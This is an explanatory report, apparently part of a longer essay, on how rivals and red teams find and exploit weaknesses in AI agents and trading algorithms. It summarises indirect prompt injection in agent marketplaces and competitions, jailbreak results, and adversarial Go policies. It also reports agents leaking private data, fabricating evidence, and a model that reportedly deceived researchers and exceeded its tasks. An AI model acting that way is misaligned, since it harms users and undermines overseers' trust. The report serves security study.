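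People with Opus agents got better prices. Items that sold through Opus in one mixed market and through Haiku in the other brought $3.64 more on average with Opus. Across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Half of all items sold for $12 or less, so these differences are considerable. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Participants also completed about two more deals when they had Opus.

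The participants who got worse deals didn't seem to notice. When participants rated individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for those made by Haiku. These averages are weak evidence, because complaints in opposite directions would cancel out. Participants also ranked their overall results from the four markets after seeing them side by side. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. The sample is too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus. Still, a company never gets even this comparison, because it sees only the deals its agent actually made.

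Anthropic notes that it "didn't make our marketplace especially competitive or adversarial". The participants were colleagues, and no agent trained against another. Some people asked their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no significant effect on whether items sold or at what price. The experiment is therefore good evidence that differences in ability can cause losses that people overlook, but it couldn't show how much more an Opus agent could have earned by studying Haiku's habits.

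*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft simulation that included deliberate manipulation. Customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a contractor, and businesses' agents answered questions and made offers. Some businesses put fake awards, invented popularity or scare stories about competitors in their descriptions. Others planted instructions for the customers' agents, a form of indirect prompt injection. GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent all their payments to businesses that planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the tactics.

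But Sonnet 4.5 had another weakness. In some conditions it always accepted the first offer, without waiting to compare it with others. All the models favored the first offer to some extent, and the first business to make an offer was typically 10 to 30 times as likely to get the order as the third. Even GPT-4.1, which showed the weakest preference, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

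A business could profit from this habit just by answering faster, without deceiving anyone, and its managers might not know why sales had risen. A red team that tested only for manipulation would have given Sonnet 4.5 an excellent score and failed to notice that its users were missing better offers.

The customers' agents also tended to make worse choices when they had more options. When a search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. A seller with a poor product could exploit this by filling the search results with irrelevant listings. But no business in the simulation could discover either advantage through experience, because neither the agents nor the market learned from earlier deals. Bansal and colleagues suggest extending the simulation to repeated dealings.

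### Failures that need more than two agents

Bargaining experiments usually involve one agent on each side, but Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents, which ran on several OpenAI models, could post in a forum, send private messages, trade goods and vote on each other's posts. They had weeks of history before the tests.

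In one test, the researchers sent a single agent a message that asked it to disclose private data and pass the request on. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and all of them complied. It then circulated for more than 12 minutes and used over 100 model calls, which the agents' own users had to pay for. (Huang and colleagues later wrote that such messages spread through more than 100 agents, which seems to confuse the size of the platform with that of the test group.)

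In another test, the researchers manipulated one agent into posting a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, and prompted a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents made up further evidence. An agent that called the thread a witch hunt got more votes against it than for it.

The attacker could also exploit an agent's caution. Three accounts under the attacker's control each asked an agent for information about a fictitious audit and named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents accepted this confirmation and complied, and one added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. In a further test, the attacker persuaded one agent to befriend another and report what it learned. Without contacting the victim's agent directly, the attacker obtained a medical schedule, details of a disability and an emergency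 contact, who in a real case would be a bystander.

Testing an agent alone would not reveal these failures, because they depend on other agents that forward, repeat or confirm a message. For example, the retailer's red team would not learn what happens when three suppliers vouch for each other's false deadlines if it played only one supplier. The team would have to imitate a whole market or test in a real one.

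Some agents on the platform also resisted attacks without any repair by their owners. A few posted warnings about suspicious messages, and one agent's statement about privacy became a top post. Other agents later used similar language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research treats this as an early sign of defence but doesn't rely on it.

The platform was live, but the attacks were organised red-teaming. Researchers chose the goals, wrote the opening messages and did not stand to profit. Their results are better evidence of what rivals could find on such a platform than of how soon they would find it.

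### The Go program that lost to a weak player

In an older case, years of ordinary play did not expose a serious flaw in KataGo, a free program for the board game Go. KataGo was released in 2019 and plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, so it always had a strong opponent that was trying to win. Professionals and enthusiasts then used it for years to practise and to analyse their games.

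Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which stayed unchanged during the training. The attacker had no access to KataGo's internal parameters, but it could check how KataGo would respond to any position. It was trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against a version of KataGo that played at a superhuman level, but lost to human amateurs.

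The attacker won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe from capture. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The trained attacker also won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other strong programs that it had never played before.

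Self-play removes the flaws that a program can easily find in itself, but it does less to remove flaws in positions that neither side tries to create. Wang, Gleave and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which anyone had exploited such flaws in the Go program KataGo, despite about three years of public use. However, KataGo's users mostly wanted a practice partner, and few had anything to gain from a trick that worked only against a computer. Those three years are therefore poor evidence of how long such a flaw would go unexploited if opponents could make money from it.

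The team's first attacker had used a different trick, which made KataGo end the game too early. After the researchers added a simple rule to prevent this, that attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it discovered the ring attack. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began including ring positions in its training, and the ring attacker's win rate against the updated program fell almost to zero. After further training, which used about half as much computing power as before, the attacker won 47% of games against this updated version running with enough search to be superhuman.

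*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three broader defences. The first was much more practice with ring positions, which KataGo's developers had already given it. A new attacker still won 91% of games against a late 2023 version, using an unrelated trick in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. The second alternated attack and repair for nine rounds. The final program usually beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker won 81% of games against it with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, and the resulting program lost 78% of games to a variant of the ring attack.

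The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round program won only 4% when that program searched more deeply before each move. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute compared with finding it. But an attacker that could train against the repaired program usually found another version of the trick.

The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that always plays an opponent just like itself is unlikely to explore unusual positions. They suggest training against a wider variety of attackers. Another option is a defence that keeps updating while an attacker is still learning.

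### What separates competition from targeted search

Competition rewards a system for doing well against whichever opponents it meets, while a targeted search rewards it for beating one. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports a large contest between AI negotiators in which warmth towards the other side was an important factor in success, and dominant agents got more out of the deals they made. Traits like these are useful against many opponents. By contrast, KataGo's attacker might beat KataGo in a tournament that included human amateurs but still finish near the bottom.

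Stronger competitors don't necessarily provide a better test. A supplier whose agent bargains well with everyone may take a little more money from a retailer without ever finding the retailer's worst weakness. A less capable agent that tries strange offers and remembers which ones worked might find it sooner. The public competitions that developers hold to find flaws avoid this problem by paying people to look for failures, which makes them closer to a targeted search than to ordinary competition between rivals.

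A live rival can become a targeted searcher if it meets the same system often, can tell how well each attempt worked and loses little when one fails. Suppose a supplier's agent tries 60 versions of its instructions, as in the profit experiment, and needs five negotiations to judge each, or 300 in total. This would take 12 weeks if the supplier sold to the retailer 25 times a week. If it sold only twice a year, the search would take 150 years, and the retailer would replace its own agent long before then.

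The supplier might not need to search for tricks on the retailer's live agent. Wang and colleagues reached all six of their target models through a commercial service that any company can use. A supplier that guessed which model the retailer's agent runs on could rehearse against a copy for the cost of the model calls. Some tricks would then fail in the real negotiation, because the retailer's instructions and spending limits would differ from the copy's. But the failed rehearsals would never appear in the retailer's logs, so the retailer would lose one of its best chances of an early warning.

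Rivals can also use weaknesses that others have found. After the Go researchers published their results, other players learned the ring trick and used it to beat several leading programs, without needing the computing power or patience that had gone into finding it.

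## What organised red-teaming finds, and how quickly

Owners can also pay people to run a targeted search and report the results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes what was then the largest public competition of this kind. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents that ran on 22 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers, including several unreleased models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosted the competition. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and some of the developers sponsored it.

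The agents worked in 44 simulated scenarios, and participants scored by getting an agent to break its rules. In one scenario, the organisers told a shopping assistant that its user was 14, and participants tried to make it buy a gun. Participants saw each reply immediately and could try again without penalty, but they didn't know which model they were attacking. Prizes totalled $171,800, including some for being first or fastest.

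Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly in every scenario. Indirect prompt injection worked in 27.1% of sessions, and direct requests to the agent worked in 5.7%.

### How 3.4% can become nearly 100%

The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks, up to five for each combination of model and scenario, and tried them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition.

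| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Single attempts in the competition | 3.4% succeeded |
| Sessions, which could include several attempts | 12.7% succeeded |
| Scenarios in which one selected attack worked | 20% to 60%, depending on the model |
| Scenarios in which at least one of ten selected attacks worked | Nearly 100% for most models |

The last figure is so high partly because the researchers had already thrown out the attempts that failed, and partly because one success in ten is enough. If each selected attack has a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or more than 99%. Even with unselected attempts at 3.4% each, ten independent attempts would have a 29% chance of at least one success, and 100 would have a 97% chance. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one trick will probably resist a slight variation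 of it. Still, for a rival who can keep trying, the benchmark result is more relevant than the 3.4%.

At the competition's average rate, a success takes about 29 attempts. Participants made 60,000 attempts a day, so 29 attempts took less than a minute. Rivals making 1,000 aimed probes a day would find a weakness as common as these in about 42 minutes on average. How soon such a weakness is first exploited therefore depends mainly on when an opponent starts trying, which favours a red team that starts before launch.

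The 62,000 successes came from a smaller number of distinct weaknesses. One template, in which participants needed to change only the requested action, worked in 58% of scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on two models from other developers. The prizes cost less than $3 per success, but the cost per distinct weakness must have been higher, even before counting staff and computing.

Participants also looked only for clear violations of stated rules. The retailer's agent broke no rule when it overpaid, so a competition like this would probably have missed the losses that profit-driven opponents caused in the bargaining experiments.

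### The 2026 competitions

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a successor competition that ran for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. It covered only indirect prompt injection, and participants usually had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing it in its final answer to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Although this rate is similar to the earlier competition's, it doesn't show whether agents had improved since 2025, because the models, the scenarios and the definition of success had all changed.

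Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 8.5% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5%, though Opus failed at least once in 13 of its 37 scenarios. At 0.5%, a rival making 1,000 probes a day would need about five hours on average to succeed once. Most rivals would probably take longer, because participants could read the whole conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. They did not test longer exchanges, in which an attacker can adapt to the agent's replies.

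For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants could have kept succeeding with only a short list of weaknesses, because nobody repaired the models during the competition and they could reuse a trick that worked. The steady success rate therefore doesn't prove that participants kept finding new weaknesses.

A few skilled people found some of the most useful attacks. One participant contributed all 63 attacks based on a template that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A rival could therefore practise on the most resistant model available and expect many of its successful attacks to work on others.

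The organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to government institutes in Britain and the United States. Of a selected set of attacks, 16% succeeded against Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose some of these attacks because they had worked against the older model, which biases the comparison in favour of the newer one.

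These counts also depend on the judges. In *Securing Agents in the Wild*, a talk on another large competition, Jain warns that simple automated judges often mistake safe refusals for successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues reduced this risk by having a program check the agent's actions in 39 of the 41 scenarios.

Gray Swan has since made the competition a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week bug bounty on production agents. The bounty's results should be more relevant to live use than results from simulated tools.

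### AI agents that test other agents

Developers can update an agent faster than anyone can organise a competition, so researchers have also automated the search for weaknesses. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to look for weaknesses in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both coding agents ran on models from MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek instead of their developers' own, and the team bypassed Claude Code's requests for human approval. The results therefore apply to production software in an unusual configuration.

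The AI researcher had to state why an attack should work before trying it, and kept an explanation only if repeated tests supported it. Its 1,228 attempts produced 117 explanations, about one for every ten attempts. Some probably overlap, because the search ran separately in 18 combinations of agent, model and task set. The largest group, with 29 explanations, involves agents accepting a claim of authority without checking it. This weakness appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations.

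Mao and colleagues then used the explanations to attack new tasks, making one attempt at each. On average, 47.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 32.8% for the best competing automated method. The success rate was lower on a task set made up entirely of indirect prompt injections, at 25% for Claude Code and 20% for Codex.

The team limited each attempt to ten minutes and 550,000 tokens, so all 1,228 attempts would take at most about 205 hours. An owner that ran the 18 searches in parallel could finish within a day, not counting the AI researcher's planning time. A search this fast could fit between two updates of an agent, and a rival could run it too.

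The researchers also wrote patches for one of the three task sets, such as a check on authorisation before an agent takes a privileged action. The success rate fell by 41 percentage points, from about 76% to 35%. The patches changed the test setup and were not product updates from Anthropic or OpenAI. The researchers measured the improvement by replaying earlier attacks, so a fresh search against the patched agents might do better, as it did against the repaired Go programs.

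### Testing by agreement between competitors

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, which is rare between direct competitors. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its models so that the other could run its tests. Both published their results in August.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were slightly better than its own best model, o3, at following a developer's instructions when a user's requests conflicted with them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In one case, Opus 4 noted in its written reasoning that a prompt was an attempt to extract a password, then revealed the password anyway. The Claude models also declined to answer up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy, which avoided errors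 but made them less useful.

In Anthropic's tests, o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

OpenAI wrote that the problems Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities, so the exercise seems to have confirmed known problems more than it found new ones. But Anthropic also tried unfamiliar scenarios, such as whistleblowing, that OpenAI considered a useful addition. Some of OpenAI's tests of Claude reused attacks that its red-teamers had developed against OpenAI's own models, so they may have missed weaknesses peculiar to Claude.

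All these models were already in public use, so opponents could have exploited the same weaknesses before the exercise found them. The exercise is evidence of what competitors can find when they have agreed to report it.

### How many known flaws attackers use

Records of conventional software give an idea of how often attackers exploit known flaws. The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November and that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, which would be about 1,400 flaws. Evidence of live attacks helps an owner decide what to fix first, because if the owner repaired flaws in the order testers reported them, most of the work would go to flaws that no attacker is known to use.

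However, the 1.4% includes only exploitation that somebody noticed. Because that share has held steady while the total number of flaws has doubled, attackers are exploiting about twice as many as before. The percentage may be higher for AI agents, since an opponent can often exploit their weaknesses with ordinary text.

A case from October 2026 shows how testing, attack and repair can overlap. PHP2Shell is the name for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. They let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) places them among that month's AI-discovered flaws. Word leaked before the fix was ready, and *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes the worldwide mass patching that followed.

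OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) gives unusually exact times because the security firm runs decoy servers that record attacks. The first apparent attempt to exploit the flaws came on the evening of 20 October, about 16 hours before the patch. During the first 48 hours, the decoys recorded attempts from only nine addresses. The decoys could not be hacked, so OffSeq could count attempts but not successful attacks.

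PHP's maintainers could have acted much earlier. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of them had known of the problem for two years. So they knew about it long before the first recorded attack but fixed it only afterwards. The audits got the flaws fixed, but the leak also gave attackers a head start on everyone who had to install the patch.

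Accounts of the damage differ. In late October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described real but limited exploitation. About a week later, Ferreira's headline described the exploit as ravaging servers, while Irei was still asking in December whether the security industry had overreacted. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that another flaw reopened the same route of attack in November, after the original flaw had been patched.

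### What red-teaming misses

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six well-known exercises and more than 100 research papers. Many of the exercises had goals as vague as finding "harmful" behaviour. Paid members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and sometimes kept producing the same easy kind of failure, which could leave harder ones untested. Expert teams had longer, and two exercises lasted six or seven months. None of the companies disclosed the full cost, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the system's owner had fixed what the testers found.

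All six exercises found problems, but none led a company to cancel a release. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an internal team may never recommend cancelling one because of its conflicts of interest, while an external team usually lacks the power to enforce that recommendation.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a later counterexample. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but confirmed in September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

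The model never reached the market, so OpenAI's tests clearly found its failures before rivals could exploit them. But the reported failures concerned the model's own conduct. They are no evidence that OpenAI would also have caught a tendency to give in to false deadlines or hard bargaining, because giving in might look like politeness in a test.

Feffer and colleagues want companies to keep red-teaming. In every case they studied, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They apply the phrase "security theater" only to claims that it can deal with every possible risk.

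Majumdar and colleagues argue that organised red-teaming is too narrow because most teams test a finished model without questioning the plan for the whole product, including whether it needs AI at all. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, partly answers this objection by describing attacks on complete systems as well as on models. But tests of a complete system can still miss failures that arise only when several agents interact.

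Test results also go out of date. Dziemian and colleagues note that newer attacks easily get past defences once reported to stop every attack, which is one reason they repeat their competition with new scenarios. Majumdar and colleagues want owners to keep monitoring systems after launch, when users behave in ways the developers did not expect. They also support a central service that would pass reports of flaws to everyone affected. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to all reports about one of its Llama models, including those about other companies' systems that use it.

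*Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a more ambitious remedy. People and specialised AI attackers would continuously test agents, both singly and in groups, inside the markets where the agents trade. When they found a weakness, the market's operators could stop the agents from dealing with each other, patch the weakness and certify the agents again before trading resumed. The testers would face the same live conditions as rivals but would have to report what they found. This would work only if someone had the authority to halt the market and the weakness could be fixed.

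The same researchers suggest a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, partly to discourage rapid probing. The tax could make millions of random attempts expensive, but a supplier that needed only 300 ordinary negotiations to find a profitable trick would hardly notice it.

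## Trading records: algorithms exploited by other traders

Traders have used algorithms to trade with strangers for decades, and exchanges record every order. Most of these algorithms follow narrow rules and have little in common with an agent built on a language model, but they faced real opponents with real money at stake. Trading records are therefore more direct evidence about adversarial deployment than any experiment, though they mostly cover cases that somebody noticed and took to court.

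An exchange's *order book* lists unmatched bids to buy and offers to sell. As MacKenzie (2015) explains in *Spoofing*, human traders and algorithms both watch it closely to gauge supply and demand. If offers greatly outnumber bids, the price will probably fall, so sellers often lower their asking prices a little. The book is anonymous, but traders can see how it changes after each order, so someone can buy a few shares, watch how the other orders move, and try again. If an algorithm responds the same way every time, a handful of trades may reveal its rule.

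### Two day traders and a pricing robot

In the winter of 2007–08, two Norwegian day traders independently worked out such a rule. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. The algorithm belonged to Timber Hill, a unit of the US firm Interactive Brokers. It was a *market maker*, which kept a bid and a slightly higher offer in the order book all day and earned the difference.

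Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment in the case, describes the weakness. Whenever someone bought from the robot, it raised both its prices, whether the purchase was tiny or large.

To exploit this, the traders first bought a fairly large block of shares at the robot's normal price. They then made several small purchases, each of which pushed the robot's prices up. Once its bid was high enough, they sold everything back to it.

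Suppose the robot bids 100 kroner and offers at 101, and moves both prices by half a krone after every trade. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101, then makes four purchases of 50 shares each at prices rising from 101.50 to 103. The 1,200 shares cost 121,450 kroner, and the robot's bid is now 102.50. The trader sells it 600 shares at that price and, after it lowers its bid, another 600 at 102. The robot has paid 122,700 kroner to buy the shares back, so the trader makes a profit of 1,250. The trick also worked in reverse, with small sales to push the price down.

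The method depended on having few other people in the market. Shares in the three companies involved, Hafslund, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell, traded so rarely that other buyers and sellers seldom interfered, and the two traders usually finished within minutes. They sometimes lost money, but one made 243,000 kroner before brokerage fees in 42 episodes, and the other made 156,442 kroner in 30. Together that was roughly $75,000 at the time, or about 5,500 kroner per episode.

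The weakness seems to have been easy to find. According to Information Age, Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper that the system was "fairly obvious" and that its behaviour became clear "after acting against it a few times". The two traders were strangers, yet they found the same flaw within weeks of each other. A tester who spent an afternoon trading against the robot would probably have found it too.

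The Oslo stock exchange noticed the suspicious trading while it was still going on. The first episode in the indictment took place on 21 November 2007, and the exchange's surveillance system began raising automatic alarms in December. The exchange assigned someone to the case in February and briefly halted trading in Odfjell's shares on 14 March, 114 days after the first episode. The last episode took place on 31 March. A manager at the bank DnB NOR also contacted the exchange several times. The bank was a bystander, but swings in one of the shares had affected its own products.

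Timber Hill's own response is harder to date. It eventually stopped moving its prices after every trade, however small. But Supreme Court judge Tønder observed that a human trader would soon have noticed the steady losses and changed tactics, whereas the robot could not correct itself until the people responsible for it discovered the fault. The scheme could therefore last for months.

### Was it a service to the market?

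The Oslo district court convicted both men of market manipulation in October 2010. It gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 270,000 kroner in total. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

The traders argued that they had helped to expose a weakness in the robot, in effect acting as an unplanned red team, and that the court should count this in their favour. All five judges agreed that the trades fitted the legal definition of manipulation, but the majority decided, with some doubt, that the law was not meant to punish such trades. The traders had made real purchases in the open, with little potential to harm the wider market, and expert witnesses said that other professionals accepted such conduct. The majority also gave weight to the repair, because the trades had helped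 to remove an inefficiency. It added that a company might sensibly choose an imperfect program and accept occasional losses to clever opponents as a running cost.

Tønder, dissenting, replied that the men had repeatedly exploited the weakness until they were caught, rather than just revealing it, and that they could have reported it to Norway's financial regulator. Reporting it would probably have ended their profits, though.

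### Orders placed to mislead

The Norwegians wanted each of their orders to go through, whereas *spoofing* uses orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone can accept them. MacKenzie writes that traders had long regarded spoofing as a kind of bluff and that some admired it. The US Congress made it a crime in 2010.

Michael Coscia, a New Jersey futures trader with 25 years' experience, was the first person to stand trial under the new law. In August 2011 he began to use two programs that placed a small order on one side of the market and several large ones on the other. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2013), from Britain's financial regulator, gives one cycle to the millisecond:

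1. The program bid $115.86 a barrel for 17 contracts of Brent crude oil. The lowest offer at that moment was $115.88.
2. Within a quarter of a second, it added three offers to sell a total of 261 contracts, at $115.89, $115.88 and $115.87.
3. Other traders took these as a sign of heavy selling, and sold it the 17 contracts at $115.86.
4. The program cancelled its large offers at once.
5. It repeated the process the other way round, with large bids, and sold the 17 contracts at $115.88.

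The cycle took about 0.6 seconds and made $340. According to the US appeals court ruling in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Seventh Circuit, 2017), Coscia's programs repeated it tens of thousands of times in about ten weeks and earned him $1.4 million. In the Brent market, 44.5% of his small orders traded in full, compared with only 0.1% of his large ones.

Coscia said he discovered the opportunity by watching his screen and noticing that trading picked up when one side of the book was much larger than the other. His programmer testified that Coscia wanted the programs to act "like a decoy", which the programmer took to mean getting a reaction from other algorithms. Like the Norwegians, Coscia needed only to see how the market responded and did not need access to his opponents' software.

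The behavior Coscia exploited was usually useful. The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2021) recounts testimony from a witness at the investment firm D.E. Shaw that its program was more likely to sell when the order book contained more offers to sell. An algorithm that ignored such imbalances would be harder to fool but would lose real information about supply and demand. Lowd and Meek's two spam filters showed a similar trade-off.

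### What the other firms noticed

Citadel, one of the largest trading firms, lost $480 to Coscia in 400 milliseconds. Teza Technologies lost $10,000 in an hour. Alexander Gerko, then a portfolio manager at GSA Capital, estimated that his firm had probably lost "low hundreds of thousands of dollars". He testified that the firm noticed large orders appearing and disappearing because it had begun to lose substantial money. A $480 loss would hardly stand out at a firm of Citadel's size, so an exploit that takes a little from each of many firms may escape notice for longer than one that takes the same total from a single firm.

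The FCA found that at least one significant trading firm left the London exchange ICE during those weeks because of how Coscia's orders affected its algorithms. Leaving protected the firm but meant the remaining traders had fewer people to trade with.

The exchange, ICE, had a much clearer view than any of the firms. Its tool flagged large orders cancelled just after a small order had traded in the opposite direction. Coscia triggered 14,141 alerts, and all other traders combined triggered 1,328. He stopped using the programs when ICE told him of its concerns.

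Rival firms' evidence mattered most at trial, when their staff explained to the jury how the orders had misled their programs. Firms had seldom complained publicly about such orders. In March 2015, HTG Capital Partners, a Chicago firm, became the first high-frequency trading company to do so, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. HTG's complaint concerned a different trader, which the Chicago exchange later identified as Allston Trading, according to Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015). A firm that complains about spoofing also reveals to the market that its algorithms can be fooled, which may help to explain firms' reluctance.

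Coscia's scheme lasted about ten weeks, but the legal response took years. The FCA fined him about $900,000 in July 2013, and US regulators imposed a $2.8 million fine and a one-year trading ban. A jury convicted him in 2015, and he received a three-year prison sentence. The appeal court upheld the conviction in 2017 and again in 2021.

All this stopped one person from exploiting the algorithms and gave others a reason not to try, but it didn't repair them. An exchange's head of surveillance told the sociologist Jakob Arnoldi, in an interview MacKenzie quotes, that a few years earlier people would have blamed the owner for programming "these stupid algos", but now they called exploiting them market manipulation. Arnoldi concluded that regulators were trying to make the world safe for algorithms. If so, owners may have less reason to fix a known weakness, and it remains open to anyone who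 doesn't fear prosecution or whose intent would be hard to prove.

### Races that last a few millionths of a second

Trading algorithms also exploit each other legally and without deception, and this happens far more often. When new information changes a share's value, a market maker's existing bid or offer is briefly out of date. Other firms race to trade at the old price before the market maker can cancel the order. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

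Ordinary order-book data show only who won such a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) also identified the losers by using the messages that firms send to a stock exchange, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. For shares in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, the study found about one race per minute in each share, or around 500 per trading day. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they accounted for about 20% of all trading volume.

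A tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change, and each race was worth only about half a tick. But the total came to about half a basis point of the value traded, or 50p on every £10,000. Market makers recover what they lose in races by leaving a wider gap between their bids and offers, so investors who take no part in the races pay for them. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that a market design without such races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%, and that the races were worth about $5 billion a year in the world's share markets.

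These figures show that constant exploitation by capable opponents need not lead to a repair. A market maker can buy faster equipment, but its competitors can too, and only the exchange or its regulator can change the rules that make speed so valuable. The top six firms accounted for more than 80% of both wins and losses, so the firms with the most experience of the problem also profited from it. The figures don't measure how quickly rivals discover new weaknesses, because everyone in the race already knows about this weakness.

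### A contest that anyone can watch

Anyone can inspect the trades on a public blockchain, whereas a stock exchange's message data are private. Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, is a shared ledger on which programs can hold and exchange digital tokens. Transactions usually wait in a public queue until a computer called a validator adds a batch of them, a *block*, to the ledger. Their order within the block affects the price each trader gets.

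Bots watch the queue of pending transactions. If a user is about to make a large purchase that will push up a token's price, a bot can buy just before the user and sell just afterwards. The user pays more, and the bot keeps most of the difference. This is known as a sandwich attack. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) documented such bots bidding against one another for an earlier place in the block. They offered ever higher transaction fees, so part of the profit went to whoever assembled the block.

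By 2023 the bots' owners had themselves become a target. Most validators now relied on specialist builders to assemble their blocks. An intermediary program called a relay kept each block's contents secret until the validator had signed a commitment to publish it unchanged. This protected the bots, because anyone who saw their trades in advance could rearrange them.

In April 2023, somebody got around this protection and took about $25 million. US prosecutors later charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno. According to the 2024 indictment, they set up their own validators and sent bait transactions to learn what the bots would respond to. When the network chose one of their validators to publish a block, the brothers allegedly offered the bots what looked like profitable trades in rarely traded tokens. The bots committed about $25 million to buying those tokens, with sales planned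 for later in the same block.

The validator then sent the relay an invalid signature, but the relay released the block's contents anyway. The brothers allegedly replaced their lure with transactions that sold their own tokens to the bots. The bots were left with almost worthless tokens. Prosecutors said the theft itself took about 12 seconds, after months of preparation.

Flashbots, the organisation behind the relay software, issued a fix within about a day. Anyone could see the losses on the public ledger, and specialists worked out the method almost immediately, so the owner noticed the exploit, repaired the flaw and saw the method become public in quick succession. The relay system had gone into general use in September 2022, so the first exploitation came no more than about six and a half months later. Timber Hill's robot lost money for over four months, with far less at stake per episode.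 The size of the theft and the openness of the ledger probably both made Flashbots' repair faster.

However, the quick fix to the relay did not help the bots' owners, who had already lost the money, partly through a flaw in software that they neither ran nor could repair. The fix also did not address the weakness they did control, which was that their bots would spend millions on obscure tokens whenever the trade looked profitable.

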